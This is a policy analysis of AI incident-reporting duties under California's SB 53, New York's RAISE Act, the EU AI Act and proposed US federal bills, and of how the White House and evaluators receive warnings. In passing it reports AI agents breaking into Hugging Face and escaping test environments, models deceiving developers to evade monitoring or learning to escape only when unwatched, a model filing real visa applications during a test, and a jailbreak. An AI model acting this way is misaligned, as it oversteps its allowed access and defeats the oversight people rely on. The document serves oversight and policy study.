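- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable danger that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
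- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under the state laws, deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone has been hurt. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, identifies this requirement of actual harm as a difference between those laws and a federal draft of June 2026. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, for example, the developer would not have to file an incident report with California until someone was injured.

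The incidents of 2026 fit the definition poorly too. No one is known to have been injured when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived the company and whether that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue it either way. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a simpler case, involving an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice form. When the form failed to load, the model went to the real State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. On these facts, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to tell the government, but it did so anyway.

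A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. The statute's reporting section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the report to include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report as it learns more, so it has little excuse for waiting until its investigation is complete.

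If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must instead tell "an authority" appropriate to the incident within 24 hours. That may be a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, but the statute does not name one. A company that had lost control of a model could reasonably call the FBI, the state police or the Office of Emergency Services, and would have to decide which before the deadline.

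Large developers must also send the Office confidential summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and communicates in writing. No other part of the law requires regular reports to an official about models the public has not seen.

### New York's RAISE Act

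Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law closely. When the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

New York gives companies a fifth as long as California does to report an incident, but the two states define an incident in nearly the same way. The shorter deadline has no effect on events outside that definition.

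### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

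- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The specific deadlines for these models are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Act itself sets no number of days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories commit to sending a first report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved.

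The Code treats the theft of a model's weights, including by the model itself, as a serious cybersecurity breach. This is stricter than SB 53 because the theft counts even if nobody is hurt. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. It is disputed how far the Act applies to a lab's internal use of an unreleased model.

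### A dangerous discovery on a Monday morning

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 7 December 2026, a large developer in San Francisco finishes testing a model that only its staff can use. The results show that the model could guide someone with little training through most of the work of making a biological weapon. The model has not helped anyone do this or deceived anyone, and its weights are secure.

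Under California law, no incident has occurred, so neither the 24-hour nor the 15-day deadline applies. If the company assesses what the finding means for its internal use of the model, it must include that assessment in its next summary. If it sent its last summary on 1 December, the next is due around 1 March, twelve weeks after the discovery.

New York requires nothing in December. If the same thing happened in January, the company still would not have to file a report within 72 hours, because the event would not count as an incident.

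Nobody has suffered serious harm, and the model is not on the EU market. The company may already have had to notify the Commission of the model, because providers must do so within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold or of learning that it will. That notice concerns the model's size, and a company could send it months before learning what the model can do. A signatory to the Code would describe the model's risks to the AI Office when it put the model on the market, which would never happen if the company decided that the model was too dangerous to release.

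No federal statute requires the company to report anything on Monday. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. But no statute backs that demand, and a test result may not count as an incident.

A few changes to the facts produce very different deadlines:

| What the company discovers on Monday 7 December | California | New York, if it happened after 1 January | EU Code, if the model is on the European market |
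|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability, with no harm | Next quarterly summary | No incident report | No incident report |
| The model has deceived its overseers during ordinary work, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk | Tuesday 22 December | 72 hours | No incident report unless serious harm follows |
| Somebody has stolen the weights, with no injury so far | No incident report | No incident report | Saturday 12 December |
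| The company has lost control of the model, and a person has died | Tuesday 22 December; 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Thursday 17 December |

### Where the reports go

All these laws require companies to report to regulators, but none guarantees that a report will reach a national security official. In California, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services "may" pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law doesn't require it, sets no deadline and names no federal recipient. Before sharing a report, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. An official who is unsure about those risks has a reason to wait.

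The power to share also has limits, because the relevant clause covers only reports of critical safety incidents and reports from the employees whom SB 53 protects. It does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use, and another clause restricts those to staff with a specific need to know. In the Monday example, such a summary is the only document that would describe the danger. California officials would have to look for another legal basis for sending it to Washington in an emergency, though they might find one.

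The Office must review the incident reports it receives from developers, but has no deadline for doing so. Its staff regularly work with federal agencies on fires and floods, and might well call one the same day about an alarming report if somebody in the Office recognised what it meant. The public will learn little from the process, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027.

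In an AI emergency, if a company takes its full 15 days to report, officials could run out of time to act before the state opens the report.

Under SB 53, the Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that follows the designated federal rules then complies with the state's reporting rules too. If the federal government set up a suitable reporting channel, California could accept reports made through it instead of requiring a second set.

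Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law also has no provision for emergency response, and that federal experts would need the authority to plan for a catastrophe and act on it. That is a fair criticism of SB 53 as a model for Congress, but less fair as a criticism of California, which cannot give orders to federal agencies.

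### Reporting anything that weakens the safety argument

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed requiring companies to report problems before anyone has been hurt. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose a national security risk. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most.

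Suppose a company's case says that its model does not pose an unacceptable cyber threat. The company would support this with narrower claims, for instance that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert find and exploit software flaws in realistic conditions. Each narrower claim needs evidence, such as test results. If a customer later shows that the model can give that help, the claim is weaker and the company has a day to report it, even if no attack has taken place.

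After receiving a report, the agency could coordinate an emergency effort to contain the harm. It could then examine the model and the company's documents to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega, who works at the evaluator Apollo Research, modelled the scheme on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which treat both accidents and near-misses as incidents.

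Under this rule, the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in June would probably have been reportable, because it was at least some evidence against Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic would have had to tell a designated agency within 24 hours of hearing from Amazon, and officials would have had Anthropic's technical account alongside Andy Jassy's. The two sides might still have disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

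One weakness of the proposal is that companies write their own cases. If a company's claims are vague or modest, later events are less likely to contradict them, so the agency would have to review the cases and reject poor ones. The word "weakens" is also very broad, because researchers often find narrow jailbreaks, and each one slightly weakens the claim that a model's safeguards hold.

It would not fully solve the problem in the Monday example either. Ortega writes about models that companies have released to the public, and mentions only in a footnote that developers could in principle write cases covering internal use too. If the San Francisco company had written such a case, claiming that its model could not help a novice make a biological weapon, its report would have been due by 09:00 on Tuesday.

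### The federal bills

Congress has been considering narrower duties. On 25 June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

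The bill covers dangerous capabilities, so it would probably apply to Monday's discovery and require a report by the following Monday. Unusually, it also requires the news to be passed further up after the first report. But the required recipients are in Congress, which can hold hearings and pass laws, while the officials who could secure a data centre that week work for the President. The Secretary of Commerce could send the report to the White House but would not have to.

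Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking record, lists it as H.R. 9925. Its definition of a critical safety incident resembles California's but drops most of the requirements for harm. In the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control each count as an incident by themselves. The June draft from which the bill grew had already dropped the need for actual harm. It also left out deception, as FPF noted, but the July text restored it.

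A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The 72 hours would start once the developer knew enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident had happened, so it could not delay the report by saying its investigation was unfinished. If death or serious injury were imminent, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. Large developers would also send summaries of the risks from using their models internally every three months, as in California.

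A dangerous ability alone would still not count as an incident. But the same bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a detailed critique of the July text. In the Monday example, the Secretary could have the power to stop the model without having received any report that it existed.

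The critique also points out that the Under Secretary would not have to pass incident reports any higher. The only compulsory route to the emergency power would be through the independent organisations that verify the roughly five largest developers, which would have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk. The President and Congress would get annual reports from 2028, but these would anonymise and aggregate the incidents and would be of no use in an emergency.

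Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stronger proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three on 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which advanced models need approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The three representatives had published an outline on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

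| Bill | What a company must report | First recipient | Deadline | Duty to pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Incident Reporting Act**, June | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | The most serious, to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours |
| **FRONTIER Act**, July text | Weight theft or tampering, catastrophic harm, loss of control, and deception of the developer | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent | None for individual incident reports |
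| **MONITOR Act**, December | Not established; approval required before release | A new regulator in Commerce | Not established | Not established |
| **SAFE AI Act**, December draft | Not established; government evaluators test models inside the company | A new regulator in Commerce | Not established | Not established |

Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' regulators and powers to block models, but not their deadlines for incident reports. Even so, the SAFE AI Act might matter most for early warning, because its on-site evaluators could see test results without waiting for the company to decide whether they were reportable. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, while the Secretary's power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately. If the evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary would again have the power to act before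 having the information needed to use it.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, but the earlier July version of FRONTIER would have displaced the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois.

### Objections to a broader duty

The most common worry about broader definitions is that officials would receive more reports than they could handle. The Canary Institute reads the July FRONTIER text as making every escape from a test environment reportable, since each is arguably a loss of control, and argues that such environments always leak. A small office could receive many reports of agents that reached the internet and did nothing there, and miss the serious one among them. Moran's bill partly addresses this by having Commerce set reporting thresholds with developers and other experts, and by sending only the most serious cases to Congress. Grading incidents by severity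 seems better than waiting for injuries, because under the state definitions officials may not hear about a theft of model weights at all.

A duty to report can also encourage concealment. If every escape leads to a federal report, a company has good reason to train its models to stop escaping. But developers can train only against the misbehaviour they detect, as the Canary essay points out, so a model may learn to escape only when nobody is watching. Officials would see fewer reports whether the model had stopped escaping or had learned to hide it. The essay recommends learning from aviation, where people who promptly and voluntarily report a near-miss almost always avoid punishment. AI companies currently have no such assurance, and after California sued OpenAI over Hugging Face, they may want lawyers to check every report closely before sending it.

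Cost is a weaker objection to the reports themselves, which can be a page long. Finding the incidents takes more work. Anthropic had to search hundreds of millions of transcripts, though a careful developer would want to do much of that anyway. The government's costs may be the greater obstacle. The July FRONTIER text gave the new Under Secretary's office no money and no power to investigate, so its staff could read what a company chose to write but could not compel it to answer a question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that a proposed requirement to assess models before release would be only as effective as the testing centre's staff and tools allowed.

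Supporters of binding rules reply that voluntary reporting has already failed. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, but they gave no examples. Anthropic's disclosures are some evidence against this claim, although they also show how much the public depends on a company's willingness to look for such incidents.

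The objection hardest to dismiss is that reports could leak. A report on a model that can design a pathogen could help someone who wants to make one, and a report of a weakness in a lab's security could help a spy. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both limit access to certain reports to people with a specific need to know. But the July FRONTIER text would also let any state attorney general opt in to receive what companies send the Under Secretary, and each one who did would add another office where a report could leak. Companies could reduce the danger by first sending a short notice of what kind of ability they had found and how urgent it was, then giving the technical details in a secure briefing.

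## How does the White House receive AI warnings now?

At the end of 2026, an AI company with urgent news for the White House knows roughly whom to contact, but there is no public sign of a working system for handling its report. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) has led the administration's work on advanced AI since October, and one of its vice chairs is building a reporting system for developers. Until he finishes it, the White House relies on voluntary promises from six companies, a 7 December memo directing agencies to encourage companies to come forward, and an informal channel from the government's testing centre.

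### Earlier federal arrangements

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to creating a compulsory federal route for warnings. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of the weights and their safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting this information every three months, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Quarterly reports would have been too slow for an emergency, though officials would have known which companies had such models.

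Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 made the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) the government's main contact for AI developers. The institute was to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed, and warn a developer whose model could seriously harm public safety. The memorandum also gave the institute's staff a defined route to the President by requiring it to report its findings, through the National Security Adviser, at least once a year.

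The Trump administration's first steps in 2026 were voluntary too. The June executive order let developers offer their models for testing before release. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* described doubts about what companies would get in return. In July the White House announced a group for AI developers and essential service providers to share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

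By early September the administration also had a framework for overseeing the most powerful models. Axios reported that it included no process for companies to report publicly on incidents their models cause before release, even though the Hugging Face break-in had been such an incident. The White House planned to keep the framework private, and the few companies it had consulted were largely relying on memory for its contents. The framework could still include a process for private reporting, but an engineer who finds something alarming at night would have no written copy to check.

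### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the SI Force on 4 October, according to CBS News, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and can brief the President directly, so a warning needs no further escalation once it reaches Clayton and he understands it.

He has three vice chairs. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's under secretary in charge of technology. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Scott Kupor came to government from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

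Gold (2026) first reported, in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on Thursday 15 October. The charter started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The members also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other research with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability", the subject closest to the loss-of-control scenario.

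*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a White House account, reported by Bloomberg, that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. Reuters calls the task force a group of advisers. Its influence in an emergency would therefore come mainly from its members' other jobs. For instance, Clayton can direct intelligence agencies to look into a suspected theft, and the FTC can investigate a company.

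In the week of the meeting, the four leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The warning came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. It shows that the White House wants to hear about incidents quickly, but it sets no deadline, so a company cannot know when a notification is late. California's law allows 15 days in most cases, which a company's lawyers might reasonably consider prompt.

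### How much of the reporting system is running?

Michael is responsible for building the reporting system. Stan says it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues". That is broader than the state laws, which mostly apply only after someone has been hurt and do not cover jailbreaks as such. If the system had existed in June, Anthropic and Amazon would both have known where to report the Fable 5 jailbreak.

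Four weeks after the charter, the system was still at the planning stage and not ready for companies to use. At the task force's meeting on 12 November, Michael talked about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to a statement described in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The White House did not mention the system in the deadlines it announced in early December.

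The companies that have signed the September accord would presumably send the warnings, and Michael or somebody he appoints would receive them. The White House has not announced a form or a deadline. Companies may already have a private number to call, since the administration has kept other parts of its AI policy private. But a number that only a few executives know would not help the engineers and outside researchers who often see a problem first.

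The scope is also uncertain. Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks are things that happen to a model or that a model does. If the San Francisco company discovers that its model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, none of these has occurred, so the discovery would be covered only if it falls under "other issues".

One advantage of putting the system under a Pentagon official is that the Defense Department can handle classified information and already works nights and weekends. But the arrangement is awkward for Anthropic, one of the most important sources of warnings, after its dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year. Its executives may prefer to take warnings to Clayton or to the Treasury, where they have other contacts. If every company reports to the official it trusts most, the government will struggle to recognize when two reports concern the same threat.

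### The September accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, five days before the President announced the task force. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which appears as SpaceX in the December list. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, lead a working group on the accord. The two-page document, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", contains four commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them as layers:

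1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems without anyone intending it.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
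4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amazon, which brought the government its most consequential AI warning of the year, has not signed it, though Clayton said in November that more companies might join.

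The accord had no dates until Thursday 3 December, when the companies met the task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, citing a White House statement. The last column of the table below shows who would receive the results under the September text.

| Deadline | What each company has promised | Who receives the results |
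|---|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The board committee |
| **31 December 2026** | Hire an external auditor | The board committee |
| **31 December 2026** | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | The public |
| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Not established |
| **31 January 2027** | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping its promises | The committee itself |

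The deadlines are less strict than they look. A company meets the second one by signing a contract with an auditor, who has no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only to aim for the board meeting date.

### Must the auditors tell the government what they find?

The accord, as Mascellino describes it, does not require companies or their auditors to report problems to the government, and the December commitments add no such duty. An auditor who discovered in February that a lab's controls did not work would tell the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. The government would hear about it only if the company or the auditor chose to tell it.

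This arrangement makes sense for ordinary weaknesses, because companies are more open with auditors who do not report to a regulator. It works badly in an emergency, because board committees often meet only every few months and, in the loss-of-control scenario, the company's own leaders refuse to slow down. Under American securities law, if an auditor finds a serious illegal act at a listed company and the board fails to deal with it, the matter must go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton once chaired. The signatories could add a similar rule for imminent dangers without sending every audit finding to the federal government.

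The choice of auditor matters too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells this kind of assessment, so she would gain from strict rules about who may do it. Her question is still reasonable, because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that has never tested a frontier model. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

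### From threats to legal relief

In October the administration hoped that fear of lawsuits, rather than new rules, would make AI companies careful enough to keep AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Some experts, however, doubted that American law covers agents that act on their own. Days after the accord, the FTC signalled that it might sue AI companies over unsafe products.

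At the task force's meeting on 12 November, officials advised agencies to limit, for 12 months or longer, the regulatory liability of companies that report serious incidents. They argued that the old standards for opening a case might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. This account comes from an unnamed official cited by the Chinese financial site 金融界. Its article, *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), describes the relief as meant for AI developers and as a reversal of October's approach. But the official statement that Reuters described mentioned only providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, which might report attacks on themselves.

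A White House memo of 7 December requires agencies to "immediately review" their policies on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents and reporting, and to take lawful steps to encourage companies to share information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Agencies have 12 months to do this. The memo also covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, according to a Bloomberg account cited in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (Stan, 2026). Clayton addressed his statement on the memo to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors" (The News International, 2026, *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information*). Those other sectors could include AI developers.

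An example with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning behind the relief. Suppose a lab has had an embarrassing incident and believes there is a 10% chance that outsiders will find out. Reporting it would cost $50 million in penalties, while hiding it would cost $200 million if someone discovered it. Hiding it therefore costs $20 million on average, so an unscrupulous lab says nothing. Regulators could make reporting cheaper than hiding by cutting the penalty for reporting to $10 million or by raising the penalty for concealment above $500 million. October's threats and November's leniency can therefore work together, as long as the threats apply to companies that hide incidents and the leniency to those that report them.

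Companies seem to need an incentive to report incidents sooner. According to Reuters, OpenAI and other AI firms often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Leniency might shorten the time that lawyers spend deciding whether to report an incident, but it can't help when the company hasn't noticed the incident. Anthropic failed to notice one for about seven months.

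### Would the relief excuse negligence?

A lab that secured its test environment badly, and whose agents then damaged someone else's systems, might escape punishment by reporting the incident promptly. If companies come to expect that, they have less reason to secure their test environments. The administration responds that companies will still have to fix the vulnerabilities they report and strengthen their defences. That protects later victims, but it doesn't help the first one or restore the incentive to prevent the damage.

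How serious the problem is depends on what the agencies decide to protect. They could promise not to use the report as evidence but still penalise the company for anything they can prove by other means. Or they could protect the company from penalties for the incident. Stan describes the safe harbour both ways, first as protection from liability for the incident and then as a promise about the information a company volunteers. Protecting only the report seems better, because it removes the main reason to keep quiet without forgiving the original mistake. Either kind of protection should depend on how quickly the company reports, so that one that waits three months isn't treated the same as one that calls within the hour.

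The relief also has limits that no federal agency can remove. A White House memo cannot stop a state or a private victim from suing, and California's case against OpenAI began three weeks before the memo came out. The memo also covers only cybersecurity, so it would probably apply to a jailbreak that lets people hack, or an agent that breaks into another company. It would not obviously apply to the San Francisco company's discovery about biological weapons, which in the example happened on the day of the memo.

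The memo is partly meant to prepare for the end of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they give the government data about cyber threats. Congress has extended the law for short periods, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*, reports that 35 industry groups asked for a further extension. The latest extension Congress passed was due to run out on 11 December, according to the South Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*. Stan writes that the protections had already lapsed in January, but Reuters and DiMolfetta described them in November as still in force. If Congress lets the law expire, companies will lose protections that agencies cannot fully replace, since only a statute can block private lawsuits.

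### The testing centre's line to the White House

CAISI's staff are the government's own source of warnings about new models, and their route to the President's advisers has also changed. In October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

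The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials told it that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages, or the White House may have settled for informal reporting instead of a transfer.

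The most likely benefit of a direct line is speed. Through the normal hierarchy, an alarming test result would go from the centre to the head of NIST, then to the Commerce Secretary, then to the White House, and either official could be travelling, busy or unconvinced. With a direct line, the evaluators could explain the result to a presidential adviser the same afternoon. The supporters quoted by ABC News mention two other benefits, more prominence for the centre and perhaps more money.

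An informal line is also fragile because it depends on particular people knowing each other, and the centre has lost two directors since April. It doesn't settle who should act either. A company's report would go to Michael and an evaluator's finding to Kratsios or Cairncross, so somebody would have to notice that both concerned the same model. Clayton is the obvious person to do that, but he could only do it if the others told him what they had received.

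Critics worry more about the centre's independence. They fear political appointees could soften or bury its findings to please the technology industry, and that politics could affect decisions about dangers as serious as biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Politics could also lead to false alarms, since an administration in a dispute with a company might welcome a damaging test result.

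The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed to the SI Force and the report on AI risks, and said the President would ensure continued American leadership. The reporting does not show that anyone has altered a finding. But the centre has stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress asked why in August. Outsiders therefore have no published results to compare with what officials later say about a model.

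## What can evaluators see, and what may they tell the government?

Evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them, and the developer usually has a say in what they publish. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, an unusually close look at its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It is not publicly known whether METR could have shown that evidence privately to an official.

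### What developers show

An evaluator may lack the newest model, enough time to test it, a version without safeguards, or the company's records of how it trained the model and what the model has done since. A developer can provide one of these freely while restricting another.

METR's check of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, shows how limited a test before release can be. METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API, which let it send the model tasks and read the answers without holding a copy of the model. It could also read the text in which the model reasons through a problem, which can reveal whether the model suspects it is being tested. But METR ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR therefore had little opportunity to find any dangerous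 skill that Anthropic might have overlooked.

Some evaluators have seen models that companies had not released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The pilot was voluntary and covered only 16 February to 16 March, so it would have missed any model finished after that.

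*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training during their autumn work at Anthropic. They neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, so they could see how fast the models were improving but could not give one a task and watch what it did.

Access to incident logs goes a step further, because the logs show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. METR examined some for its inquiry into the July break-in. Its staff have also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Anything the monitoring misses is also missing from the logs, so people who read them later won't see it. It is unclear whether any outside evaluator has examined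 a lab's training data.

If testers get the version the public will use, the model's refusal to answer may show only that its safeguards work. A spy who steals the weights can train the safeguards away, so an official worried about theft needs to know what the model can do without them.

### CAISSI, the British institute and METR

None of the three best-known evaluators can force a company to hand over a model.

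| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Part of the US Commerce Department | Part of the British government | Independent non-profit |
| **Models before release** | Those that companies volunteer, for up to a month under the June order | The most capable ones, by agreement with developers | Some, by agreement with developers |
| **Models in internal use only** | Not established | Not established | Four companies' models in early 2026 |
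| **Company records** | What companies share voluntarily | Not established | Extensive at Anthropic from August to October 2026 |
| **Route to senior American officials** | An informal line to a White House office | Through the British government; terms not established | No public one |

The British institute is much better funded than CAISI and has close relations with the labs. A Foreign Office minister, Chris Elmore, told an MP on 3 December that the institute still tests the world's most capable models before deployment, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). Because it is part of the government, it can presumably brief ministers quickly, and they can telephone Washington. Its agreements with developers may limit what it can pass on.

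The institute also depends on American decisions. The June order on Fable 5 cut off its testers, who were one of the few teams that had spent a long time attacking the safeguards that worried American officials.

British politicians have started to question the voluntary arrangement. In September the chair of the science committee asked the government what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Later that month the business committee invited four AI companies to give evidence. Its suggested questions included whether the law should require safety testing before release (UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)).

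### Models that stay inside the company

Even compulsory testing before release could come too late. If Anthropic had offered the government a full month with Mythos before the April launch, testers would have received it around 7 March, eleven days after the company's own staff. That delay could matter a great deal for a model that helps to design its successor, though it might not for a chatbot. If the company never released a model, testers would not receive it at all.

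METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment. Even when a model has no outside users, a foreign state can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or it can act without instructions on the company's network.

A pause in releases can make the problem worse, though it may well be the careful choice. If testing is tied to the release date, a pause also delays the test while the company still has the model. The MP whom Elmore was answering had asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and Elmore did not say whether the British institute had tested that model.

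Anyone who studies only public models may also misjudge the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. He thinks one could still argue from public models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

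### Who controls what an evaluator says?

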